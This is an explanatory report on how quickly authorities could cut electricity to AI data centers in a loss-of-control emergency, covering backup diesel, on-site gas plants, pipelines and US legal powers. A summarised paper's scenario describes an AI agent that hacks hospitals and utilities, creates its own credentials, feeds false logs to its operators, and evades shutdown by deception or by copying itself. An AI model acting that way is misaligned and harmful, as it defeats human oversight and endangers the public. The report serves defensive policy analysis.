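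In a loss-of-control emergency, how long the data center keeps running matters more than how much total computation it does. If the dangerous system can run on a tenth of the chips, fuel that would last two days at full load could keep it active for one to three weeks, assuming the operator can't or won't shut it down.

Running fewer chips also makes resupply much easier. With a 10% fixed load, the one-gigawatt site needs 40 tankers a day, or one every 36 minutes, instead of 210. A determined operator with access to fuel might keep that up for months. Cutting grid power without blocking diesel deliveries may therefore stop most of a large site's computing, but never all of it.

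### AI halls built without backup

Some AI data centers have given up much of this protection. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft says it chose the location of its Fairwater site near Atlanta for its reliable grid power, which allows the company to "forgo traditional resiliency approaches for the GPU fleet." These include on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution, which feeds each server through two separate power paths. The company says the design saves money and gets the site running sooner.

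Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 321 megawatts and provides the equivalent of 374,000 H100s. By Epoch's figures, that is nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024. If the site lost its grid connection, most of that capacity would probably stop within seconds. A server's own power supply stores only enough energy for a small fraction of a second.

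Microsoft does have some energy storage at the site to smooth out sharp swings in power draw, which occur because thousands of GPUs start and pause together in a large training job. The storage might also carry part of the load briefly in an outage, but Microsoft doesn't give its capacity. The company's statement covers only the GPU fleet, so other equipment, such as data storage, may have backup power.

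The design makes economic sense for training. Microsoft says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning it expects the site to have power 99.99% of the time for what 99.9% would normally cost. At 99.99%, the site would go without power for about 53 minutes a year. Generators and UPS systems could save at most those 53 minutes, while the 32,000-GPU training job described earlier lost time to other causes at a rate of at least 260 hours a year.

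That calculation covers only accidents. A developer that feared a deliberate cutoff would have more reason to buy generators, or gas turbines that run all the time. Until it did, cutting the power to a site like Fairwater Atlanta would stop its computing in little more than the time needed to issue and carry out the order. The earlier example would take six hours instead of 48, because the site would not have 42 hours of backup power.

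It is unclear how common this design is. Microsoft presents Fairwater as a departure from the traditional cloud data center, which suggests that most of its older sites have conventional backup. Microsoft also has a Fairwater site in Wisconsin, but its explanation for leaving out generators is about the Atlanta site. The closest precedent is cryptocurrency mining. CIGRE USNC notes that miners typically have neither a UPS nor backup generation, so when a mine disconnects from the grid, its computers stop.

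The design may spread because training can tolerate an interruption and developers in a hurry will welcome anything that shortens construction. But demand for constant service may limit it. A company with paying customers wants its models available at all times, so it must either pay for backup or move the work to another site when one fails. Microsoft may prefer to move the work, since it designed Fairwater to handle different kinds of AI work and connected it to its other data centers. Anyone planning a cutoff would need to inspect the backup at each site, because one campus could keep running for seconds and another of the same size for days.

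### What an abrupt stop costs a training run

A training run keeps its current state in the memory of thousands of GPUs, which loses its contents when the power fails. The developer therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else the run needs to continue. After an interruption, the operators load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. If the power fails at a random moment, the run loses half a checkpoint interval of work on average.

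The best interval is a compromise. Suppose saving a checkpoint pauses training for a time C, the interval is T, and the run suffers an interruption every M on average. The share of time lost, ignoring the restart itself, is roughly

C ÷ T + T ÷ (2M)

The first term is the cost of saving and the second is the cost of repeating work. Saving more often raises one and lowers the other. The total is smallest when

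T = √(2 × C × M)

At its reported failure rate, the 32,000-GPU job had about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. If each checkpoint pauses training for a minute, the best interval between checkpoints is about 18 minutes, and a sudden power cut erases nine minutes of work on average. If the pause is ten seconds, the best interval is seven minutes and the average loss is under four. Even with an hour between checkpoints, the average loss would be only half an hour.

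A large training run already recovers from several interruptions a day, and a power cut destroys little more work than any other interruption. A site with even a few minutes of battery power can save a final checkpoint before it shuts down and lose almost no work. Restarting the whole site takes longer than replacing one failed server, though, because operators first have to restore the cooling, then bring the load back gradually and find any equipment that failed in the shutdown.

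The checkpoint stays on disk through the outage, and the local utility cannot affect any copy stored at another site. The developer mainly loses the time its chips sit idle. The run loses as much computing in one day without power as it would in 160 interruptions that each erase nine minutes of work.

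## What changes when the site burns gas to make its own electricity?

A data center with its own gas-fired power plant can lose the grid and keep computing for months, because the plant draws fuel from a pipeline, while a diesel generator stops when its tank is empty. Engineers call this on-site supply behind-the-meter generation, because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

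### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) sort the equipment into three families in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

- Gas turbines burn fuel in compressed air and use the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, produce 30 to 115 megawatts each and take five to eight minutes to ramp up. The biggest turbines produce about 400 megawatts.
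- Piston engines produce between 0.5 and 20 megawatts each, so a large campus needs hundreds of them.
- Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame. The solid-oxide type that data centers buy runs at several hundred degrees and takes hours to start from cold.

Piston engines and large turbines differ in how well they cope with a blackout. To recover from a complete shutdown on its own, a plant must be able to start without outside electricity, which is called a black start. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the market tracker Cleanview, says that Caterpillar's piston engines can do this without extra equipment and start in under ten seconds. A large turbine usually needs a smaller generator or a battery to turn it first.

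Most of these plants also have large batteries, mainly to steady the load. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the GPUs' demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings twist turbine shafts and wear them out, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb them.

### What opening the breaker does

The simplest arrangement uses the gas plant as backup. When the grid fails, the UPS powers the site until the generators start, just as it does with diesel. Piston engines start well within the five minutes a typical UPS might last, but an aeroderivative turbine might not reach full output in time. Once the generators are running, the fuel supply no longer limits the site to 42 hours or any other fixed period.

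In the second arrangement, the plant and the grid supply the site together. Holbrook and colleagues give three examples for a data center that needs 1,000 megawatts, which differ in how much power it generates locally and how much it may import. The table shows how much power each would have left after a cutoff, and adds a site with no grid connection.

| Local gas generation | Import limit | Supply left without the grid | Supply left without gas |
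|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| 1,200 MW | None | 1,000 MW | None |

The third column assumes that the local plant keeps running after the site is disconnected from the grid. In the first row, a plant that had been supplying a quarter of the load suddenly has to supply all of it. Its generators slow down, and their protection systems switch them off within seconds unless batteries fill the gap or the site drops 750 megawatts of load almost at once. Opening the breaker would barely affect a plant that was already supplying the whole site.

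The local plant also has to supply the inertia and fault current that the grid would normally provide. Inertia is the momentum of heavy spinning machines, which keeps the frequency from changing too fast. Fault current is the surge that lets a breaker detect a short circuit. Holbrook and colleagues report that turbines and engines can push five to ten times their normal current into a fault, while batteries and fuel cells can push 1.2 to 2 times. An off-grid site powered only by batteries and fuel cells may therefore produce too little current to trip its breakers during a short circuit. Operators can add synchronous condensers, spinning machines that supply inertia and fault current but generate no power.

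In the third arrangement, full island operation, the site has no grid connection, so an order to disconnect it from the grid would have no effect. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Sterling, Virginia, this way since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Eight turbines supply all the site's power, and the company plans to connect it to the grid later.

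A site that relies only on its own gas generators has somewhat less reliable power than one on the grid. Enlit World's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026) puts a single generating unit at roughly 90% reliable, so developers install spare units. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for 99% to 99.9% uptime, or between 9 and 88 hours without power a year, which AI training can tolerate.

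A data center that gets its electricity from a power plant next door may still have to follow the grid operator's orders. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements that pair data centers with power plants that already served the grid. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, the plants must return their full output to the grid, and the data centers must cut their demand or switch to backup power.

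### How much of this exists

Data centers worldwide have about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating and 114 gigawatts planned, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of the 115 planned projects are in the United States.

Cleanview's first count, which *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* describes, found 46 US projects. By mid-2026 it had 59, with about 90 gigawatts of planned generation. Only 1,990 megawatts were operating, at four sites:

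- Colossus 1 and 2, with 1,498 megawatts between them
- Stargate Abilene in Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, with 360 megawatts
- Vantage's site in Virginia, with 132 megawatts

Another 1,094 megawatts were under construction, 32 gigawatts had permits, and developers had only announced the other 53 gigawatts. Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026. He expects 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits and construction.

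The analytics company Enverus expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of all the capacity added (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). The 22.5 gigawatts is a quarter of the capacity planned for Cleanview's projects. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, although it also describes buyers who have no site for their turbines.

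Two gigawatts is roughly the demand of two very large campuses, so cutting grid power can still affect most AI computing, but the exceptions include some of the biggest sites. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was about to start up an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment and more than 500 piston engines.

### Colossus and the state line

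xAI started the trend in Memphis in 2024. The utility could not connect Colossus 1 for years, so the company brought in mobile gas generators from June and had its first GPUs running by early September. The grid connection came later. Holbrook and colleagues cite Colossus 1 as a site whose generators moved into a backup role once the utility delivered power, so some of the capacity that Cleanview counts as operating probably stands idle most of the time.

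Satellite images that Cleanview commissioned in May 2026 show nearly 60 turbines across Colossus 1 and 2. Many are trailer-mounted machines of about 35 megawatts each, which the manufacturer, GE Vernova, claims it can install in 14 days. The images are good evidence of how many turbines are on site, but not of how many are running. Thomas also reports 324 megawatts of batteries by May 2025 and estimates xAI is aiming for about a gigawatt.

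Colossus 2's computing halls are in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. Its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

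The project therefore has two host states. Tennessee's authorities could order the utility in Memphis to disconnect the halls, but the turbines in Mississippi could still supply them. Mississippi's regulators could stop the computing in Tennessee by shutting down the turbines, but only if the halls could not draw enough power from the grid.

### How much gas a gigawatt needs

A typical small turbine uses about 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a kilowatt-hour, which is an efficiency of 34%. A one-gigawatt site uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, and a cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant needs

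24,000,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,037 = 231 million cubic feet a day

Efficient engines need less gas. Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, has contracted to send 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a campus called Nexus Hubbard. Holbrook and colleagues say that is enough for about 750 megawatts of piston engines, which works out to 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt.

At ordinary pressure, a day's gas for the one-gigawatt site would fill a cube more than 600 feet on each side. Cooling the gas to about −260°F turns it into liquefied natural gas (LNG), which takes up about one six-hundredth of the space. A day's supply of LNG is 2.9 million gallons, compared with 1.68 million gallons of diesel for the same electricity. The site would also need insulated tanks and equipment to turn the liquid back into gas.

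Gas companies store these volumes in salt caverns thousands of feet underground. Fortune (2025) reports industry estimates that developers plan only about half the new storage the country will need. Caverns protect a data center against a regional shortage, but they're usually at the far end of the pipeline, so they don't help if someone closes the valve outside the site.

A data center that burns gas to make its own electricity depends on a pipeline instead of the grid, and a few companies control the pipelines. Argus' *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports that Energy Transfer agreed to supply about 900 million cubic feet a day to three data centers for Oracle, which builds and runs much of OpenAI's computing capacity. That is enough gas to generate about four gigawatts of electricity.

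### Gas in the pipe, second fuels and trucks

When a valve closes upstream, the plant can keep burning the gas left in the pipe, which engineers call linepack. The usable amount is roughly the pipe's volume multiplied by the pressure drop in atmospheres.

Energy Transfer wants to build a 17-mile pipeline to Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico. The pipe would be 24 inches wide, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*, which gives it an internal volume of about 282,000 cubic feet. If the pressure starts at 800 pounds per square inch and the plant can run until it falls to 400, a drop of 27 atmospheres, the plant could draw about 7.7 million cubic feet of gas from the pipe. That would run a one-gigawatt site for 48 minutes. At the pipeline's planned flow of 400 million cubic feet a day, the same gas would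 last 28 minutes. Piston engines and fuel cells can use gas at much lower pressure than large turbines, so they could run somewhat longer.

An island site with no other fuel would therefore stop sooner after a gas cutoff than a conventional site would after losing the grid. If the order again took five hours to issue and the pipeline operator needed an hour to act, the time to bind would be about seven hours, compared with 48 for the site with 42 hours of diesel. Batteries can extend the time to bind. Meta's planned plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, would have enough storage to replace nearly all of its 350 megawatts for two hours.

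Operators can also arrange for a second fuel. A dual-fuel turbine switches to diesel when the gas pressure drops, and how long the site can run then depends again on how much diesel it has. Holbrook and colleagues mention stored LNG and a second pipeline as alternatives. Fuel cells and most gas engines can't burn diesel. When Jupiter's developers switched to fuel cells in April 2026, they dropped both the gas turbines and the diesel generators they had planned.

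Trucks can carry compressed gas, but not much of it. *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电* (鲍), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, cites Holbrook's calculation that one large trailer would supply 100 megawatts at Jupiter for about 40 minutes. At that rate, 100 megawatts would take 36 trailers a day, and a full gigawatt would take 360, or one every four minutes. Diesel for the same site would take 210 tankers. *Oracle moves gas by trucks to keep its AI data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that compressed gas delivered by truck also costs about four times as much as gas at a main pipeline hub.

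Developers truck in gas when a pipeline is late. Oracle has done this at a data center near Salt Lake City for more than a year, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). *Certarus launches Utah CNG hub for hyperscale data center* (Gas Processing News, 2026) describes a contract to supply gas to a 60-megawatt site in the same area until its pipeline is ready.

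A hundred megawatts would be only about 4% of Jupiter's planned generation, but at Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of compute to power, 100 megawatts of computing equipment provides about 117,000 H100-equivalents. As with diesel, closing the main supply while leaving the roads open would stop most, but not all, of the computing.

### Who can stop the gas, and who else loses it

Gas companies can and do cut customers off quickly in shortages. In January 2019, a fire at a compressor station in Michigan reduced supplies during extreme cold. The utility, Consumers Energy, asked its largest customers to use less, and General Motors suspended work at 11 plants within about a day. In February 2011, New Mexico Gas Company shut off whole towns, about 30,000 customers, to maintain pressure in the rest of its network. Crews then spent about a week going from building to building to relight appliances.

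Those customers lost gas because they shared a network. A large data center often has its own branch line, and closing the valve on that line stops only the data center. Reducing the flow in a main pipeline could also reduce the supply to homes, factories and the power stations that feed the grid.

Several bodies can order or approve a restriction:

- The pipeline company can curtail deliveries under its contracts and published terms. It cuts customers with interruptible service first, then those who have paid for firm service.
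- State regulators control pipelines that stay within one state. As a winter storm approached on 12 February 2021, the Railroad Commission of Texas issued an emergency order that put homes and hospitals first and the power plants serving them second. A private plant that supplies only a data center would have ranked below both.
- The president can declare a gas supply emergency under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 and allocate gas to high-priority users such as homes.
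- The federal pipeline safety agency can close a pipeline that it considers hazardous, without a prior hearing if the danger is urgent.

In a real shortage or after an accident, these powers work within hours. Congress and the states did not write them to stop a particular customer's computing, and a government that used one that way would have to persuade a court that the shortage or hazard was real. Ending the service permanently takes even longer, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, generally has to approve before a pipeline company can abandon a service.

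Gas supply can also depend on the grid. During the 2021 storm, Texas utilities shed load to save the grid and cut power to some gas facilities, which left power plants with even less fuel. A site with no grid connection may still rely on pipeline compressors that run on grid power.

### New Mexico and the missing pipeline

New Mexico has shown how much leverage a host government has before a plant starts running. The developers of Project Jupiter, part of OpenAI's Stargate data center program, plan to install up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells there, near the Mexican border.

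The state had made such a plant easier to build. *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data center* (Guzman, 2026) describes a late amendment to a 2025 law on modernizing the grid. The amendment allows private power networks of 20 megawatts or more and exempts them from state regulation unless they sell to a utility. A legislator who co-wrote the law said she felt "hoodwinked" when she learned whom the amendment helped.

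But the project still needed permission to lay its gas pipeline, and 0.6 miles of the route crossed state-managed land. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again on 14 July, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). FERC's staff caused a separate delay in April by objecting that the application lacked a required review of historic sites.

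Other federal officials tried to speed the pipeline up. Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks 'Green Chile' pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management used emergency powers to shorten an environmental review from a year to 14 days, which cleared 16 miles of the route. That didn't speed up the state's stretch. In August, Energy Transfer postponed the opening from that month to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power only in mid-2028.

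The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then told FERC that its environmental review was inadequate. He wrote in the filing that Jupiter in its current form "cannot function without the pipeline", according to Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review of proposed Project Jupiter gas* (2026). A dozen other states urged FERC to approve the pipeline quickly. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than 4,000 workers were on the site and the buildings were nearly finished but had no power. The developers were also negotiating with El Paso Electric, the local utility, for backup power.

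The fuel cells also need an air permit, and the developers revised their design again in October. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026) reports that the developers and the state asked in early November to cancel the December hearing. The decision will probably fall to the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has said she will pause large data center projects on her first day in office.

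A dispute over 0.6 miles of land has delayed the pipeline by at least six months, or by eight or nine if Holbrook and colleagues are right. At the four-month rate, AI capabilities double about twice in that time. OpenAI has lost less than that suggests, because it has other campuses and Oracle may be able to install some of the chips elsewhere. New Mexico's officials were acting on concerns about land, pollution and water, and were not trying to slow AI.

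The state was in a strong position because the developers needed new permission from it. Once the pipeline is running, stopping the project would require the state to withdraw permission it had already given, and the developers could fight that in court while the chips kept running.

### Data centers beside nuclear plants

A site powered by a nuclear reactor would be far less exposed to a fuel cutoff than one that burns gas. A reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so an embargo on nuclear fuel might take longer to affect the site than an embargo on chips.

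But a reactor depends on the grid in other ways. US safety rules require an outside source of electricity to help cool the reactor, and most American reactors shut down if they suddenly lose their grid connection. So disconnecting the whole plant would probably stop a data center that draws power directly from it, except for whatever the data center can run on backup power. It would also take about a gigawatt of supply away from everyone else. Disconnecting only the line between the plant and the data center avoids that loss.

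Few such sites exist. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, planning to take up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant. FERC refused to approve an expansion of the direct supply, and in 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to route the power through the grid instead. A grid disconnection would then work there as it does on any other campus. Meta has also signed contracts for nuclear power, but Thomas found a 400-megawatt gas project under construction for its Prometheus campus in Ohio.

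### How long a project needs to leave the grid

A developer that expected a grid cutoff could try to build its own power supply first. Enverus estimates that piston engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells take about 18 to 24 months to reach commercial operation, and that a large combined-cycle plant takes up to 80 months. Combined-cycle plants burn less gas for the same amount of electricity because they also generate power from the turbines' waste heat, but they take longer to build. At the four-month rate, capability would double between four and a half and six times in 18 to 24 months.

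Colossus 1 shows that a developer can move much faster if it finds mobile generators, a gas supply and a tolerant regulator. Few developers could repeat that at short notice. Turbine makers have sold their production slots past 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, which is one reason developers are rushing to buy piston engines. The wait for an air permit varies even more. Texas authorized a 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in 26 days, while Jupiter's developers first applied in November 2025 and still had no permit a year later. A new pipeline can take longer than the plant. A 13-mile branch line in Louisiana needs 19 months from its federal application to its first gas delivery.

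Money is less of an obstacle. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment and calculate that an AI developer could earn that back in about 20 days. It would take five or six months using Thomas's more conservative revenue figure of $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. Either way, starting operation a few months earlier could cover the cost of the plant.

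Developers already have a strong reason to build these plants, since a new grid connection takes more than four years on average. The plants protect a site against a cutoff even if that isn't why the developer built them. Withholding parts and technicians would eventually weaken a plant, but far too slowly for an emergency. Caterpillar's engines, for example, are due for a partial overhaul only after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly continuous running.

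Most developers also plan to connect to the grid later and keep their generators as backup. Such a site would have two separate power supplies, each possibly large enough to run all its chips. Stopping it would take two orders, one to the utility and one to the pipeline company, and the cutoff would not take full effect until the slower one did.

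## Who can lawfully order a data center's power cut?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan, concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state authorities in the United States would have the legal power to cut its electricity quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would have to go to court.

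### The Brown University argument

Colgan and colleagues place a power cut at the end of a six-step ladder, because it is the costliest and least precise response.

| Step | Response | Who acts | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or access tokens that nobody knows about |
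| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection keeps it online, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
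| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

Officials would reach the last step if the developer wouldn't act, couldn't act, or had lost control of its credentials and monitoring to the AI system. They might also reach it if nobody could agree in time that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause all of these problems at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

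The scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, a building that houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down, because the license gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

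Cutting the grid connection would be a clumsy response to that scenario. The utility's customer is probably the colocation operator, so disconnecting it would push every tenant onto backup power and leave the agent running. The operator could instead cut power to the firm's racks alone, downstream of the batteries and generators.

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including hardware that is hard to find, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the agent could be at any of many smaller sites. The Virginia accidents support the point about backup power, although there the data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials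 can find it and issue an order.

The paper offers a diagnosis and doesn't propose a new law. It criticizes existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains the legal gap that the paper describes. Grid rules don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, least of all because something inside it is harming people thousands of miles away.

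### The American powers compared

The table shows the main powers that an American official might try to use.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Notice to the site | Would danger from an AI system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202(c) order | Electricity shortage or similar grid emergency | Energy secretary | None required | Only if it caused a grid emergency |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Load shedding, or a shortage close to it | ERCOT, through the utility | Reasonable notice before a switch to backup | No |
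| PJM's curtailment plan (rejected) | Approach of a grid emergency | PJM, through the utility | Passed on by the utility | No |
| Grid security emergency order | Attack or solar storm that threatens the grid | President, then energy secretary | None required | Yes, if the system threatened the grid |
| Economic sanctions | Foreign threat and a declared national emergency | President and Treasury | None required | Only with a foreign source |
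| Defense Production Act | Scarcity of something national defense needs | President and federal agencies | None required | Doubtful |
| Governor's disaster powers, as in Texas | Severe damage, or an imminent threat of it | Governor | None required | Possibly |
| Temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm, plus a legal claim | Judge | None in urgent cases | Yes |

Most legal powers over electricity exist to keep it flowing to as many people as possible. They apply when there is a shortage, and a data center that is doing something dangerous doesn't necessarily cause one.

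### Section 202(c) and the 2026 orders

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can declare an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The secretary can act without notice or a hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Energy Department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the two years before the article was published.

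The secretary has much less discretion over remedies than over what counts as an emergency. The statute lets the secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity. These remedies all help to supply power, and they don't include disconnecting a customer to stop its computers.

In 2026 the Department of Energy nevertheless found a way to use the section to take data centers off the grid. Its *Order No. 202-26-06*, issued during a winter storm on 26 January, let PJM direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run. PJM could do this only just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, when ordinary customers are about to lose power or already have. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, defense facilities, emergency call centers, water treatment and similar needs.

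The department gave PJM further orders in May, June, July, September and October. In its May application, PJM (2026) asked for authority to have data centers use their own generators "instead of grid power", so the measure relies on the same equipment that keeps computers running through a cutoff. Utility Dive reports that the May order would affect only large users with backup generation. An order of this kind would not cover a GPU hall without generators, such as the one at Fairwater Atlanta, even though a real disconnection would stop it within seconds.

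The department can issue these orders quickly. It approved PJM's January request on the same day and did so again in September (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The May and July orders took a day, and the June order took three days.

Reaching the data centers took longer, because PJM doesn't deal with them directly. It instructs the companies that own the transmission lines, those companies work through the local utilities, and the utilities' account representatives contact the customers. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) went out on 29 January, three days after the order took effect and two days before it expired, when PJM was still working out with the transmission owners how to implement it. By early July, PJM could warn data centers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't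 handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. A government could likewise save days by preparing its procedure in advance.

PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana, told Hoplamazian in late July that they hadn't used the authority to move data centers to backup power. The department's most recent order gave PJM that authority from 13 to 16 October, but PJM didn't need it. The grid never went past a level 1 alert, according to kilovar1959 in *The October Tell*, a pseudonymous newsletter. Florida may be an exception. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation ran there during a cold spell in February, when the department issued three emergency orders, but many generators in Florida serve buildings other than data centers.

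### Could an AI emergency count as one of the "other causes"?

A September 2026 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduced the government's chances of using the phrase "or other causes" against an AI system, though the phrase looks broad enough to cover almost anything. In that case, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, the Department of Energy had ordered J.H. Campbell, an aging coal plant in Michigan, to keep running after its planned retirement, arguing that the region faced a long-term shortage of generating capacity.

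The court vacated the order. It found that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions that the statute doesn't support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The law firm Benesch interprets the ruling as limiting section 202(c) to immediate threats to the grid's reliability (*D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant*, 2026). The department's regulation defines an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. An AI system that attacks hospitals doesn't cause such a shortage, and disconnecting its data center wouldn't relieve one.

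But an order can take effect long before a court strikes it down. The department first issued the Campbell order on 23 May 2025, almost 16 months before the ruling. An energy secretary who read the statute too broadly to disconnect a data center might therefore stop the computing and lose the case afterwards. The developer would probably ask for an emergency stay, however, which a court could grant within days. Colgan and colleagues' claim covers only what officials can lawfully do, so this possibility doesn't refute it, but a government in a real emergency might well risk losing in court.

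The utility would also have to consider its own legal risk. The statute protects companies that comply with a 202(c) order from penalties under environmental law, even if a court later sets the order aside. But Congress wrote that protection with power plants in mind, and it wouldn't obviously help a utility whose customer sued for breach of contract.

### Texas Senate Bill 6 and PJM's rejected plan

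Texas has done more to prepare for disconnecting data centers. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them during load shedding, with exceptions for some critical industrial and gas facilities. The law also lets ERCOT call on large customers to switch to backup generation or reduce their demand when a shortage becomes severe. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has split the detailed rules across several proceedings.

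The law would not authorize a cutoff because of what a data center's computers were doing, but the equipment it requires could make it easier to carry out a cutoff ordered under other legal authority. If a court ordered a Texas utility to disconnect a new campus, the utility should already have a switch and a procedure for using it. That would shorten the second part of the time-to-bind sum, but not the site's endurance.

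PJM sought a related power in August 2026, when it proposed letting new data centers connect without bringing additional generating capacity if they agreed to reduce their grid demand as an emergency approached. FERC rejected that part of the proposal on 9 October, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The commission found that it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

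The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, while the states regulate sales to final customers such as data centers. A regional grid operator can order load shedding in a shortage, but broader authority to disconnect data centers would probably need support from the states or a new federal law.

FERC approved PJM's registry of customers that use at least 50 megawatts, which will record where each site is and how its demand will grow. The registry could help officials find large AI campuses, but it won't list which models are running there. The colocation data center in the Brown scenario could be too small to appear in it.

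### Attacks on the grid, foreign threats and scarce supplies

Another part of the Federal Power Act, section 215A, comes closer to covering an AI emergency. Congress added it in 2015 to deal with cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms that endanger the grid. Once the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order the measures needed to protect or restore the grid's reliability, without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the emergency continues.

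The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities. If it were about to disrupt the grid, the president could plausibly declare an emergency, and the secretary could order the local utility to disconnect the building that houses it. The government would have to argue that the disconnection protected the grid, which might be hard if the site had days of backup power. A court might also ask whether a cyberattack that no human intended is a "malicious act", as the statute requires. If the agent attacked only hospitals, section 215A wouldn't apply.

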